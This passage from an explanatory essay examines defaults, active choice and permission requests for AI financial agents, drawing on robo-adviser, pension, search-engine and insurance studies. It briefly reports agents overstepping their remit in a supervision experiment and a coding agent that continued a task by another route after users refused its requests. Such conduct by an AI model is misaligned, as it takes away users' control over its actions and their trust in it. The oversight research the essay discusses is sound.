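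The fund's poor returns don't prove that Wealthfront had bad motives. An analyst at Morningstar, an investment research firm, suggested that Wealthfront had relied too much on results from a period of falling interest rates. But the strategy doesn't fully explain the poor returns, since an index of risk-parity investments gained more than 50% over the life of the fund, according to Bloomberg. Years of poor results had not driven everyone away, though some of the remaining clients may have wanted the fund. It still held almost $1.3 billion when Wealthfront announced its closure in November 2024, up from about $860 million in May 2019. Wealthfront ended the arrangement much as it had begun it, by default. Its *Important Updates Regarding the Risk Parity Fund* explains that if clients took no action, the company changed their target portfolios to ones without the fund.

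### The cash in Schwab's free portfolios

Charles Schwab's robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, charged no advisory fee. Customers chose to sign up, but Schwab decided how much of each portfolio to hold in cash. It sent this cash to its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid customers.

Schwab told customers that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the amount of cash in their robo-adviser portfolios, and advertised the service as free of hidden fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment firms, found that Schwab's own analysis contradicted this by showing that, under most market conditions, the cash would leave customers with less money without reducing their risk. In the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden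 Fees* (2022), its head of enforcement said that the cash level "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

The cost to each customer depended on the size of the portfolio and on market returns. A customer with $50,000 in the service, a tenth of it in cash, would earn $200 a year less if the cash returned four percentage points less than the investments it replaced. That is more than the $125 a rival with an open fee of 0.25% would charge. In years when markets fell, the cash would reduce the customer's losses.

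Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to customers, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The findings covered March 2015 to November 2018, so customers waited years for the money. A federal judge had dismissed a private class action over the same product six days before the settlement, according to ThinkAdvisor (2022). Schwab now discloses to customers that it earns income from the cash and that the cash lowers returns "under certain market conditions", according to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*.

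Wealthfront's clients forced a price cut within two months, while Schwab's cash arrangement drew a penalty only after seven years. The clients may have differed, but Wealthfront's charge was also easier to see, because it was a published fee that people could compare with their other fees. Schwab's customers would have had to work out what their cash might have earned elsewhere. The cost of the savings agent in the invented app would be just as hard to see, because missed interest never appears on a statement.

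### Who gains from automated advice

Automated advice can also help people a good deal, even when the firm behind it has mixed motives. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied a free tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in 2015. The tool took the shares a customer already owned, could add up to 15 widely traded ones, and calculated the mix with the best expected return for its risk. It showed the customer how this mix compared with their current portfolio, and a customer who agreed could place all the trades with one click.

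Customers who had owned only one or two shares gained most. On average, they roughly doubled the number of shares they held, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Those who already owned more than ten had less to gain. They ended up with slightly fewer shares and somewhat less volatility, but their returns didn't improve. They also traded more, so they paid the brokerage more in fees. All groups became less prone to common mistakes, such as selling winners too early and holding on to losers.

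People who try a new tool may be about to change their habits anyway, so D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the brokerage had its advisers phone customers to promote the tool. They compared customers who answered and used it during the call with customers who didn't answer, and the results held. The comparison is imperfect because customers who answered could still decline to use the tool, but it rules out the possibility that the advisers had simply called the customers most likely to benefit.

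These investors were unlike the passive savers in pension plans. They had more money at the brokerage than other customers, logged in more often, and had to approve the trades. The benefits might therefore shrink if a firm switched such a tool on for everyone. But a passive customer with all their money in one company's shares might gain more than these investors did.

Even these active investors left most settings unchanged. By default, the tool optimized for the best return for the risk, and customers specified a level of risk or return instead in fewer than 5% of cases. The brokerage's choice of goal therefore shaped nearly every portfolio, although each customer had chosen to use the tool.

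### A test for whoever sets the default

These cases suggest that a default deserves trust to the extent that its setter gains when the user gains. One can test this by listing what the agent could do with the money, working out what each option would earn the user and the setter, and checking whether both would rank the options in the same order. Wealthfront and the pension providers earned more from their own funds even when other funds were better for savers. Schwab earned more from cash, which its own analysis showed would usually lower customers' returns.

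The test does not measure competence. A setter with no conflict of interest can still choose a bad fund, and the Indian tool helped some customers even though the brokerage earned money from trading. Some setters are not businesses; in Sweden, for example, a state-run fund receives the pension savings of people who don't choose a fund.

To apply the test to the invented app's savings agent, suppose again that a customer has $5,000 to spare. The bank pays 0.1% on checking and 3.3% on savings, and earns 6% by lending the money out. One outside account pays 4%, plus a $50 referral fee to whoever sends it a customer. Another pays 5% and has no referral fee.

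| Where the $5,000 goes | Customer's interest in a year | Bank's margin | Referral fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's checking account | $5 | $295 | $0 |
| The bank's savings account | $165 | $135 | $0 |
| Outside account paying 4% | $200 | $0 | $50 |
| Outside account paying 5% | $250 | $0 | $0 |

A bank that runs the agent ranks the options in exactly the reverse order from the customer. It might still offer the agent, because a margin of $135 is better than losing the deposit to a competitor. Competition can therefore push the bank to move idle cash into its own savings account, but it gives the bank no reason to look for a better account elsewhere. The conflict is smaller for other tasks. For instance, a bank that has to refund stolen money gains when its agent spots fraud. A customer could reasonably trust the same agent to watch for suspicious payments without trusting it to choose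 a savings account.

**An agent from an AI company that earns referral fees** would choose the 4% account. The customer would earn more than with the bank's agent but $50 less than at the best rate. If the company earns a fee for each new account, it also gains by moving the money more often than necessary. Pension plans have a similar arrangement, in which outside funds share their fees with the plan's provider. Pool and colleagues cite a US government report that found payments ranging from 0.05% to 1.25% of the money invested. Such payments make a provider more willing to offer other companies' funds, but they also give it a reason to prefer the funds that pay the most. A flat fee for every account would solve this problem only if the companies offering the best accounts agreed to pay it.

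Suppose only the customer pays the agent's provider, at $3 a month. The provider earns $36 a year wherever the money goes, so it has no reason to steer the customer away from the 5% account. But it earns the same amount if the agent stops looking for better rates, and a customer who has forgotten the subscription costs very little to serve. Charging a share of the extra interest would reward the provider for finding better accounts. With investments, though, such a fee could encourage too much risk, because the provider would share in the gains but not the losses.

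Paying for an agent with better incentives also makes sense only for customers with enough money. With $5,000, the customer keeps $214 after paying the subscription, compared with $165 from the bank's free agent. With less than about $2,100, the subscription costs more than the extra interest from the higher rate, and the customer would be better off with the bank's agent despite its conflict of interest.

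## Making people choose: active decisions and permission requests

The bank in the invented app could ask its customers what they want instead of setting a default. The next time they opened the app, they would see two buttons, one to let the agent manage spare cash and one to refuse, and the app would show their balance only after they pressed one. This design is called an active choice. It has no default, so the person must state a decision.

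An opt-in agent also needs a yes before it starts, but a customer who never answers goes without the agent, just like one who considered the offer and turned it down. With an active choice, customers have to answer to get either result, and saying no takes as much effort as saying yes.

### A form that employees had to return

Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large US financial company that had used active choice without meaning to. Until November 1997, new full-time employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the company's 401(k). The company treated a missing form as a refusal, but it didn't publicise this or penalise people who ignored the form. Only 5% of employees failed to return it, probably because it came in a packet with tax and employment forms that the law required. The company then replaced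 the form with a phone number that new employees could call to join. It made the change for convenience and didn't expect it to affect how many people saved.

Carroll and colleagues compared about 2,200 people hired in the first seven months of 1997, who had to return the form, with about 2,300 hired in the same months of 1998, who had to call. After three months, 69% of the first group had joined the plan, against 41% of the second. The second group took 30 months to reach 69%. After three and a half years, the gap was only 5 percentage points, so the form mainly led people to join sooner when they would have joined eventually anyway.

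The deadline doesn't seem to have pushed employees into writing down any number that came to mind. On average, those who had to return the form chose a savings rate close to the one that similar employees in the other group had reached after 30 months. Their rates also varied less from what their age, pay and other traits would predict. Carroll and colleagues read this as a sign that the choices weren't haphazard, though they admit that people who thought hard about their own circumstances might have chosen more varied rates.

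The company didn't assign the two systems at random, and it made other changes at the same time, such as letting employees borrow from their pension accounts and join on any day of the year. Carroll and colleagues think these changes made the plan more attractive, in which case the form's true effect was larger than 28 points. But they can't separate the effect of having to answer from the effect of using paper instead of a phone. The company also added at least 50 cents to each dollar that employees saved, up to 5% of pay, which made it easy to say yes.

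Participation was lower than the 86% that Madrian and Shea found under automatic enrolment at a different company. But none of these employees saved at a rate their employer had picked.

### When a good default works better

Making everyone decide wastes the time of people whom the default would have suited. Carroll and colleagues built a model to weigh this wasted time against the losses from procrastination. In the model, each employee has an ideal savings rate *s* and starts at a default rate *d*. For every period spent at the default, the employee loses κ(*s* − *d*)², where κ measures how much the difference matters. An employee whose ideal rate is twice as far from the default therefore loses four times as much.

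A simpler example shows why the people in the middle matter most. Suppose, as in the earlier procrastination example, that deciding takes effort worth £40 and that people count everything later at half its value. Three customers have the same default, which costs each of them a different amount per month.

| Monthly loss from the default | What the customer does | Cost over three years with the default | Cost if the bank requires a decision |
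|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | Stays, reasonably | £36 | £40 |
| £10 | Keeps putting off the decision | £360 | £40 |
| £50 | Leaves at once | £40 | £40 |

Requiring a decision saves the second customer £320 and costs the first only £4. The third customer would have acted anyway. A default does the most harm to people who lose a substantial amount by keeping it, but not enough to make them act.

In the full model, the effort of deciding varies from day to day, so people who can wait may find a more convenient moment. They also foresee their own delays. Carroll and colleagues find that active choice works best when people's needs differ widely and they have a strong tendency to procrastinate. When needs are similar and people are fairly prompt, a default in the middle of the range is better. When needs differ but people are fairly prompt, the best default can be at the edge of the range, which suits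 some people well and others so badly that they opt out immediately.

These results depend on people knowing what suits them. Carroll and colleagues think people roughly know how much to save. Workers in one survey put their ideal rate at 14% of pay on average, close to what many financial experts recommend. The researchers doubt that people know how to invest, so they would require people to choose a savings rate but keep a default fund.

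A bank could divide the decisions about an agent in a similar way. Customers know whether they are comfortable with software moving their money and roughly how much they need within reach, so the bank could ask them about both. Few could say how the agent should forecast their bills, so the bank could decide that itself. However, the model also assumes that whoever sets the default wants people to be as well off as possible. That isn't true of a bank choosing where the agent puts spare cash, which is a reason to ask customers about more decisions than the model implies.

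### A choice screen and a paid trial

Many employees at the financial company already wanted a pension and only needed a prompt to say so. People who have never tried the alternative may need more than a prompt. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* by getting Google users to consider Microsoft's Bing. They recruited Americans from an online survey panel and recorded their searches on desktop computers for two months. The results cover 1,461 people, 96% of whom used Google at the start.

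The economists randomly assigned the Google users to groups. One group had to choose a default search engine and then received instructions for setting it. Another could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to make the same choice without payment. A third could earn $10 by making Bing their default for just two days, and received no further messages about it.

| What Google users experienced | Bing's share of their searches late in the study |
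|---|---|
| No attempt to change their search engine | About 1% |
| A required choice | 2.5% |
| An offer of payment to use Bing for two weeks, then a required choice | 22% |
| An offer of payment to make Bing the default for two days | About 40% |

When Google users had to choose a search engine, only 1.2% picked Bing. Of those who accepted payment to use Bing and did so for two weeks, 33% kept it. Two months after the study began, Allcott and colleagues asked some of the people who had stayed with Bing why. Two-thirds said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

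The group with the two-day offer wasn't asked whether to keep Bing when the trial ended. Among those who accepted the offer, Bing still had 46% of searches after two months. When asked why they still used it, 38% said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to simulate different policies. A choice screen in Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise it by 39 points but cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would be using a search engine they liked much less than Google. If a choice screen appeared after people had used Bing for a while, Google would lose 15 points and users would be about as well off as before. These estimates come from paid survey takers, who may be unusually willing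 to change a habit for $10.

People asked to pick an AI agent for their finances from a screen would probably pick the name they already know, which for many would be their own bank's. They would then have chosen the bank's agent without ever seeing another. Trying a rival first would make the choice better informed. But if the trial continues until the customer cancels, keeping the rival becomes the default, and some people will keep it because they forgot about it.

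A trial also teaches people less about a savings agent than about a search engine. After two weeks, a customer would know whether the agent had left enough in checking to pay the rent, but not that another agent would have found an account paying 5%. Some people may also keep an agent after a trial just to avoid the trouble of setting up another.

### Choosing an agent and approving its actions

People choose an agent once, or perhaps once a year, but might approve its actions several times a day. Both the observer and the approver in Mills's scale may have made an active choice at the start.

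People seem to prefer keeping the final say. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser suggested a move that the player could accept or change, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate made a move that the player could not veto. All three used the same AI model, and players could always ignore the AI and move for themselves.

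When asked which they would want in future, 44% of players chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% no AI. Yet groups did best with the delegate. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the largest possible gain from trading. Access to a delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser.

The delegate's advantage is less certain than it looks from those figures. It was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help. They attribute the advantage to players spoiling the AI's suggestions, since players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, usually making them more cautious. But accepted offers made with the AI's help were almost as valuable in the adviser games as in the delegate games, and just as common. The bigger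 difference was in the offers players made on their own, which were more valuable in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that better players may have chosen not to delegate. The adviser's users also had less time to think, because the AI took about ten seconds of each one-minute turn.

The players weren't necessarily wrong to prefer an adviser to a delegate. They were deliberately not told how good the AI was, and one player explained, "I also like that I still have full control." The delegate in the game worked only for the player, but keeping control matters more when an agent might favour its provider.

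Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent announces an action and carries it out unless the user objects in time. People would not have to approve every action, but their silence would count as consent, as it did with Wealthfront's risk-parity fund.

### How programmers answer permission requests

Most of the available evidence on how people respond to repeated permission requests comes from coding. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. It originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

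Users approved 97% of these permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This figure alone doesn't prove that they were careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person will approve 97 of them, and Anthropic accepts that most were probably routine. The approval rate for harmful requests would be more useful.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some of the agent's actions went beyond what it should have done, and people explicitly approved most of those.

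Programmers also choose to receive fewer permission requests as they gain experience. Anthropic's usage data, as summarised by jc-aiwiki, show that new users automatically approve all of Claude Code's actions about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. Anthropic notes, in a passage reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that the default required users to approve each action, so part of the increase may come from people changing a setting they had never liked. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving more trusting users in the data.

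The same experienced users interrupt the agent more often: the rate rises from 5% to about 9%. They do so especially when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. So at least some of them now watch the work and step in, instead of approving actions in advance. A bank customer could do the same only if they had the agent's activity in front of them, as a programmer at work often does.

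Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 programmers and other software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How they handle permission requests | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
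| Check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |

People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the reality is probably worse. The interviews suggest why attention fades. One practitioner said that approving everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish a job. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as proof that the user wants future requests approved automatically.

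In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for many Claude Code users, instead of asking them each time. The company says automated review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. That may well be true, though the company also benefits when its agent can work longer without stopping. Users can choose a different setting, but those who never look at their settings now observe the agent's actions instead of approving them, a change they didn't ask for.

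Some of this should apply to financial agents too, but the pace of requests is very different. A savings agent that makes two transfers a week would take years to make as many requests as a coding agent can make in a few days, so its user might keep reading them. The user of an agent that shops, pays bills and trades could stop reading much sooner. Programmers can also usually read the command they are approving and restore an earlier version of their files if it goes wrong, but someone whose agent sells shares by mistake can buy them back only at the new price.

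### Does asking more often give more control?

Going from no permission requests to a few surely helps, because the person can then stop a mistake before it happens. Human supervision also helps outside coding. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied agents using websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked in the company's favour. The agents often fell for these designs, but less often when a person supervised them. However, the supervisors found the work mentally demanding, their attention narrowed, and they still missed some of the tricks.

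When an agent asks about everything, people start approving automatically. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a month, two of which would be serious mistakes, and its user will examine only ten. If the agent asks about all 200 and the user picks ten at random, each mistake has a 5% chance of being examined. If it asks only about the ten that are most costly or hardest to undo, and the mistakes are among them, the user will examine both. The real difference would be smaller, because most people look harder at requests that seem risky, but the 190 routine requests would still use up attention and add little protection.

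It makes sense for an AI to ask permission less often and save its requests for costly or irreversible steps. Moving money between a customer's own accounts is usually easy to undo, so a log may be enough. The AI should ask before paying a stranger, taking out a loan or selling shares. Salerno and colleagues recommend that each request also show whether and how the user can reverse the action.

This approach needs someone to decide in advance which steps are serious, and that isn't easy. In Yan's experiment, some people wrote their own rules for what the agent could do, but those rules blocked less of its overreach than approving each action did. Asking every time therefore had some value, despite all the bad approvals. When participants could set a standing rule, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them. If customers won't decide which steps are serious, the bank will decide for them,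 and a bank that earns more from some transactions than from others has an interest in that decision.

A refusal may also block less than the user intended. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about turning down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task in another way. The agent may have respected every refusal, but the practitioner couldn't tell. Similarly, a customer who turns down one risky fund might find that the agent has bought a similar one, unless the customer can rule out the whole category.

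Even a customer who reads every request carefully can approve or refuse only what the agent proposes. If the agent asks to move $5,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 3.3%, an attentive customer would say yes, and would do so again the following month. They would see a reason to refuse only if the request also showed that another account pays 5%.

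## How to judge whether a default leaves people better off

Economists usually use people's choices to work out what they want. This method fails when the choice depends on the default. At the insurance company that Madrian and Shea studied, most new hires stayed out of the pension when they had to sign up, and most stayed in when they had to opt out. Neither result shows how many of them were better off saving.

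The same thing would happen with an AI agent. Suppose a bank offers a savings agent to 100 customers. Over a year, 60 of them would each gain £120 from using it, because they have idle cash. The other 40 would each lose £90, perhaps because the agent sometimes leaves them short before payday and they pay overdraft charges. Turning the agent on or off takes effort worth £30, and only 30% of the people with a reason to switch it on or off do so.

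If the agent is opt-in, 18 customers end up with it, compared with 88 if it is opt-out. Those 88 are the 60 who gain from it and 28 of the 40 who lose. Depending on which default it had picked, the bank could report from its own records that 82% of customers don't want the agent or that 88% do.

### Adding up the gains and losses

Since the example is invented, one can look past the choices and add up what happens to each customer.

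- **Opt-in:** 18 customers gain £120 each and spend £30 of effort, which comes to £1,620.
- **Opt-out:** 60 customers gain £7,200 between them without doing anything. Twelve of the others turn the agent off, at a cost of £360, and the remaining 28 lose £2,520. The total is £4,320.
- **Active choice:** All 100 customers spend £30, or £3,000 in all. If everyone chooses correctly, 60 of them gain £7,200, which leaves £4,200.

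Opt-out wins, but only by £120, and small changes to the example alter the ranking.

| What changes | Opt-in | Opt-out | Active choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £1,620 | £4,320 | £4,200 |
| The agent costs those it harms £150, not £90 | £1,620 | £2,640 | £4,200 |
| The effort of acting doesn't count as a cost | £2,160 | £4,680 | £7,200 |
| The agent helps 40 customers and harms 60 | £1,080 | £480 | £1,800 |
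| A tenth of customers choose wrongly when asked | £1,620 | £4,320 | £3,120 |
| The totals cover three years, with one decision at the start | £5,940 | £13,680 | £18,600 |

Opt-out works well when the agent suits most people and does little harm to the rest. Active choice is better once their loss passes about £94. In the original example, opt-out beats active choice only if more than a quarter of the harmed customers turn the agent off, so a bank that made this difficult could make opt-out the worse design.

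Active choice does better in the three-year figures because customers make the effort once and gain from it every year. This applies if the agent stays the same. If the bank changes it so much that customers need to decide again each year, the one-year figures are the better guide.

A total also leaves out how gains and losses are distributed. Under opt-out, 28 customers each lose £90 through an arrangement they never asked for, whereas under opt-in nobody ends up worse off than before the bank launched the agent. Someone who thinks a bank shouldn't harm some customers to help others could reject opt-out even where it has the highest total. Also, £90 probably matters more to someone close to their overdraft than £120 does to someone with cash to spare.

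### Is the effort of leaving a real cost?

Economists disagree more about the row that ignores effort than about anything else in the table. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, show why. In their model, each person behaves as if leaving the default had a cost, γ (the "as-if" cost), and leaves only if the option they like best beats the default by more than γ. A second number, π, between 0 and 1, is the share of that cost they would really suffer if they left. Leaving therefore makes them worse off by πγ, before counting what they gain from the better option.

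The value of π depends on why people stay. It is 1 if leaving takes hours of paperwork and hard thinking and people judge this correctly, and 0 if they never noticed there was a decision to make. Present bias puts π between the two. Someone who counts later benefits at half their value and faces £40 of effort will leave only for a gain of more than £80, so γ is £80, but only £40 of that is real. An economist would infer an enormous γ for a naive procrastinator who never leaves, but almost none of it would matter for that person's welfare.

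Records of what people do can reveal γ but not π. Knowing why people stay with a default helps in estimating π but doesn't determine it. Blumenstock and colleagues traced much of the inertia in Afghanistan to the mental work of deciding how much to save, but someone still has to judge how bad that work really is. Goldin and Reck suggest looking at what people pay to avoid similar chores, such as by hiring a tax preparer, or asking people who left a default whether they feel better for it. Both methods have weaknesses. For example, people may hire tax preparers because of the same bias that keeps them in a default.

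Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) had hoped to avoid this problem. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, they calculated the best default savings rate under several rival explanations of inertia and found that it hardly changed. If the best default is the same under every plausible explanation, an employer doesn't need to know which one is true.

Goldin and Reck refitted that kind of model to one of the companies in the data, which added 50 cents to each dollar that employees saved, up to 6% of pay. When the employer could only set a default rate between zero and 15%, they agreed with Bernheim and colleagues that 6% was best whatever the value of π, because it collected the whole match. They no longer agreed once Goldin and Reck also let the employer require a decision, a policy called active choice. Active choice was the best policy when π was below 0.08 but the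 worst when π was close to 1, because it forced everyone to make a real effort that many had sensibly avoided.

In Goldin and Reck's model, the average as-if cost for an employee earning $40,000 was $2,028, and 8% of that is $162. At that employee's wage of $19 an hour, choosing a savings rate would have to take more than eight hours to be as bad as losing $162. They think this is too long to be plausible, which favours active choice.

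They also point out that active choice is riskier. With the 6% default, the average employee loses between $160 and $200 compared with getting their ideal rate for no effort, whatever the value of π. With active choice, the loss could be anything from nothing to $1,760. An employer who considered every value of π equally likely would expect an average loss of about $920 with active choice and $160 with the default. So an employer could believe that active choice is probably better and still reasonably choose the default.

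The 8% threshold is specific to that company and that model, and should not be applied to bank customers. It rests on an as-if cost eight times the $250 that Choukhmane estimated. But the dependence on π is general. In the 100-customer example, opt-out beats active choice only if at least £28.64 of the £30 effort is real. If people overestimate the effort by even 5%, the bank should ask them to choose.

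### The default that fewest people leave

A popular rule of thumb avoids these calculations. In 2003, Thaler and Sunstein, the economist and the lawyer who popularised the use of defaults in public policy, proposed that whoever sets a default should pick the one that the fewest people opt out of. Applying the rule only requires counting how many people opt out, and a default that many people reject is presumably a bad one.

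Goldin and Reck give four conditions under which the default that fewest people leave is also close to what the people who stay would have wanted. Most of the apparent effort of leaving has to be real. People's ideal options have to cluster evenly around a typical one. A default that is too high has to hurt as much as one that is equally too low. Finally, people who find it hard to leave have to want much the same things as people who find it easy.

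Outside those conditions, the rule can go badly wrong because it leaves out everyone who would stay with whichever default they were given. In the original example, 18 customers act if the agent is opt-in and 12 if it is opt-out, so the rule favours opt-out, which does have the highest total. Now suppose the agent costs each customer it harms £200, and still only 30% of them turn it off. The rule still favours opt-out, because 12 is fewer than 18, but opt-out now has a total of £1,240, less than the £1,620 from opt-in. A bigger loss ought to lead more people to turn the agent off, but only if they connect the loss with the agent. A bank could cite the same 12% opt-out rate whether the agent cost each customer it harmed £90 or £200.

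A company can also reduce opt-outs by making it harder to leave. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, describe British insurers that made customers phone to stop a policy from renewing automatically, instead of letting them do it online. Fewer people would have cancelled as a result, but that wouldn't be evidence that those who stayed liked the policy.

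A bank could get better evidence by running a trial in which it switches the agent on for a random half of customers, as Roshan did with its savings accounts, and compares interest earned, overdraft charges and card debt between the two halves. This would measure the default's effect on people's finances without treating their silence as approval. It would not measure the effort and worry of dealing with the agent.

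### When people choose badly

Active choice loses much of its appeal if people choose badly when asked. In the table, a 10% error rate cuts the total for active choice by more than £1,000. Goldin and Reck find a similar sensitivity in pensions. If employees who make an active decision save about 7% less than would be best for them, the 6% default beats active choice even when none of the apparent effort of leaving it is real. Whether people do save too little is disputed, and the studies Goldin and Reck cite put the share of Americans who save enough anywhere from under 50% to over 80%.

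Part of that dispute is about values, because policymakers who agree on how people behave can still prefer different defaults. Choukhmane finds that an employer or government should prefer an opt-in pension to automatic enrolment if it is no more patient than the workers and gives no extra weight to low earners. Tax breaks and employer matches already push people to save more for old age than they would otherwise choose. A policymaker who is more patient than the workers, or who cares more about the poorest of them, should enrol everyone at roughly the rate that earns the full match.

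This is less of a problem for a savings agent, because almost everyone would agree that earning more interest on the same cash is better. An agent that invests is closer to the pension case, because it trades safety for return. Whoever sets its default has to decide how much risk a customer who hasn't stated a preference should bear.

### Will agents put an end to inertia?

The totals so far assume that how much an agent gains for one customer doesn't depend on how many others use an agent. That is reasonable for a bank's first few thousand users, but it can't hold if agents become common, because someone has to pay the extra interest.

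McKinsey's *The end of inertia* predicts this kind of upheaval. McKinsey sells advice to banks, and the article tells them how to prepare, so the firm has some interest in making the threat sound large. The article argues that banks profit from the gap between what customers could earn and what they bother to earn. In June 2025, the national rate on US savings accounts was 0.38%, while the best online accounts paid more than 4%. An agent could close much of that gap by continuously moving idle cash to wherever it earns most.

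McKinsey estimates that if 10 to 20% of consumers in Europe used such agents, banks' net interest margins could shrink by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. A net interest margin is roughly what a bank earns on its loans and investments minus what it pays for its funding, as a share of those assets. McKinsey's article doesn't include the calculation, but the figure is about what one would get if 10 to 20% of all deposits started earning around three percentage points more. For that to happen, users would have to move nearly all their deposits, including money they need for bills, or hold a larger share of deposits than their share of consumers. The second is quite possible, since people who are keen on AI tend to be richer.

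McKinsey cites as a precedent Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money market fund launched in 2013 that had attracted $268 billion of idle cash by 2017. This shows that people will move enormous amounts of money when it is easy and the reward is clear. But Curinos, another consultancy to the industry, notes in *The End of Deposit Inertia?* that real-time payments, one-click switching and high-yield online accounts were each supposed to get customers to move their deposits, and that most stayed put each time. Curinos nonetheless thinks this time may be different, though it calls the speed and extent of the change an open question.

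Inertia is strong among bank depositors. In *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits*, Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025) used records from more than 900 US banks and found that only 5 to 15% of depositors open a new account in a given year. Accounts close more often because the holder has moved house or died than because the holder found a better rate. Higher rates have only a small effect. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper, a rise of one percentage point reduces the share of inactive depositors by 0.4 points, so at that pace a five-point rise would reduce it by 2 points.

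The best reason to expect more from agents is that they can make the decision to switch, whereas the earlier inventions only made switching easier for people who had already decided. But somebody has to turn the agent on. An opt-in agent will mainly reach people who were already willing to act, and a bank that turns one on for everyone has little reason to let it move their money elsewhere. An agent could end inertia in the way McKinsey describes only if it were independent of the bank and still reached people who do nothing, and no product on sale in 2026 meets both conditions.

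The Mills review is more guarded. It says that agents could, in theory, change prices in savings and insurance by continuously moving money, provided enough consumers delegate and the industry adopts trust frameworks (shared rules for recognising and authorising agents). If the £300 billion that Mills counts in low-interest accounts earned three percentage points more, British savers would gain £9 billion a year before banks responded.

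### What happened when insurance customers became less passive

Whether a default leaves customers better off can depend on how companies respond. In *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, Handel (2011) estimated what would happen if people found it easier to switch health plans. With prices held fixed, they would be better off because more of them would have a plan that suited them. But if prices adjusted to who was in each plan, consumers as a group would be worse off than if they had stayed passive.

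The reason is adverse selection, in which the people who cost most to insure concentrate in the most generous plans. Suppose ten people have a generous plan. Five are healthy and cost the insurer £1,000 a year each, and five are ill and cost £5,000 each, so the plan breaks even at a premium of £3,000. Four of the healthy members then notice that a basic plan would suit them better and switch. The average cost of the remaining six is £4,333, and the premium rises to match. The four who left chose sensibly, but the people who are ill now pay £1,333 more for the same cover, and the last healthy member has a stronger reason to leave too. Inertia had kept the premium down by keeping healthy members in the plan. In Handel's estimates, reducing inertia doubled the harm from adverse selection.

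*Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* reached the opposite conclusion about California's health insurance exchange, a marketplace dominated by four insurers. It too found that adverse selection gets worse when inertia disappears. But insurers had to compete harder because they could no longer count on customers staying, and average premiums fell by 13.2%. The overall gain was $902 per person a year. The gains were much smaller in simulations without dominant insurers or without risk adjustment, which California uses to compensate insurers that attract sicker customers.

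The two results are consistent, because making customers more active helps most when companies have been charging passive ones well above cost, and can backfire when passive customers have been keeping a shared insurance pool affordable. An agent that switches its user's health cover every year could therefore do harm even if each switch was right for that user. Savings accounts don't have this problem in the same form, because one saver's deposit costs a bank about as much as another's.

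Regulators can also stop companies from exploiting passive customers. British home and motor insurers used to offer new customers a low price and then raise it at each renewal, a practice known as price walking. From 1 January 2022, the FCA required them to charge renewing customers no more than they would charge an equivalent new customer.

Chan and colleagues, economists at the FCA, found that the worst of the practice stopped. Existing home insurance customers had paid £95 more than new ones on average, and afterwards paid £49 more. In motor insurance, new customers are riskier and ought to pay more. They had been paying only £21 more than existing customers, and the gap grew to £109.

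The rules had little effect on overall prices. Chan and colleagues estimate that they lowered the average motor premium by £6.63, or less than 2%, though the figure could be anywhere from £0.68 to £12.59. Over ten years, that would save drivers about £1.6 billion, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA had predicted. They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices. New customers lost their cheap deals, and the data can't show whether those who gained were vulnerable people who had never shopped around or wealthy people who hadn't bothered to.

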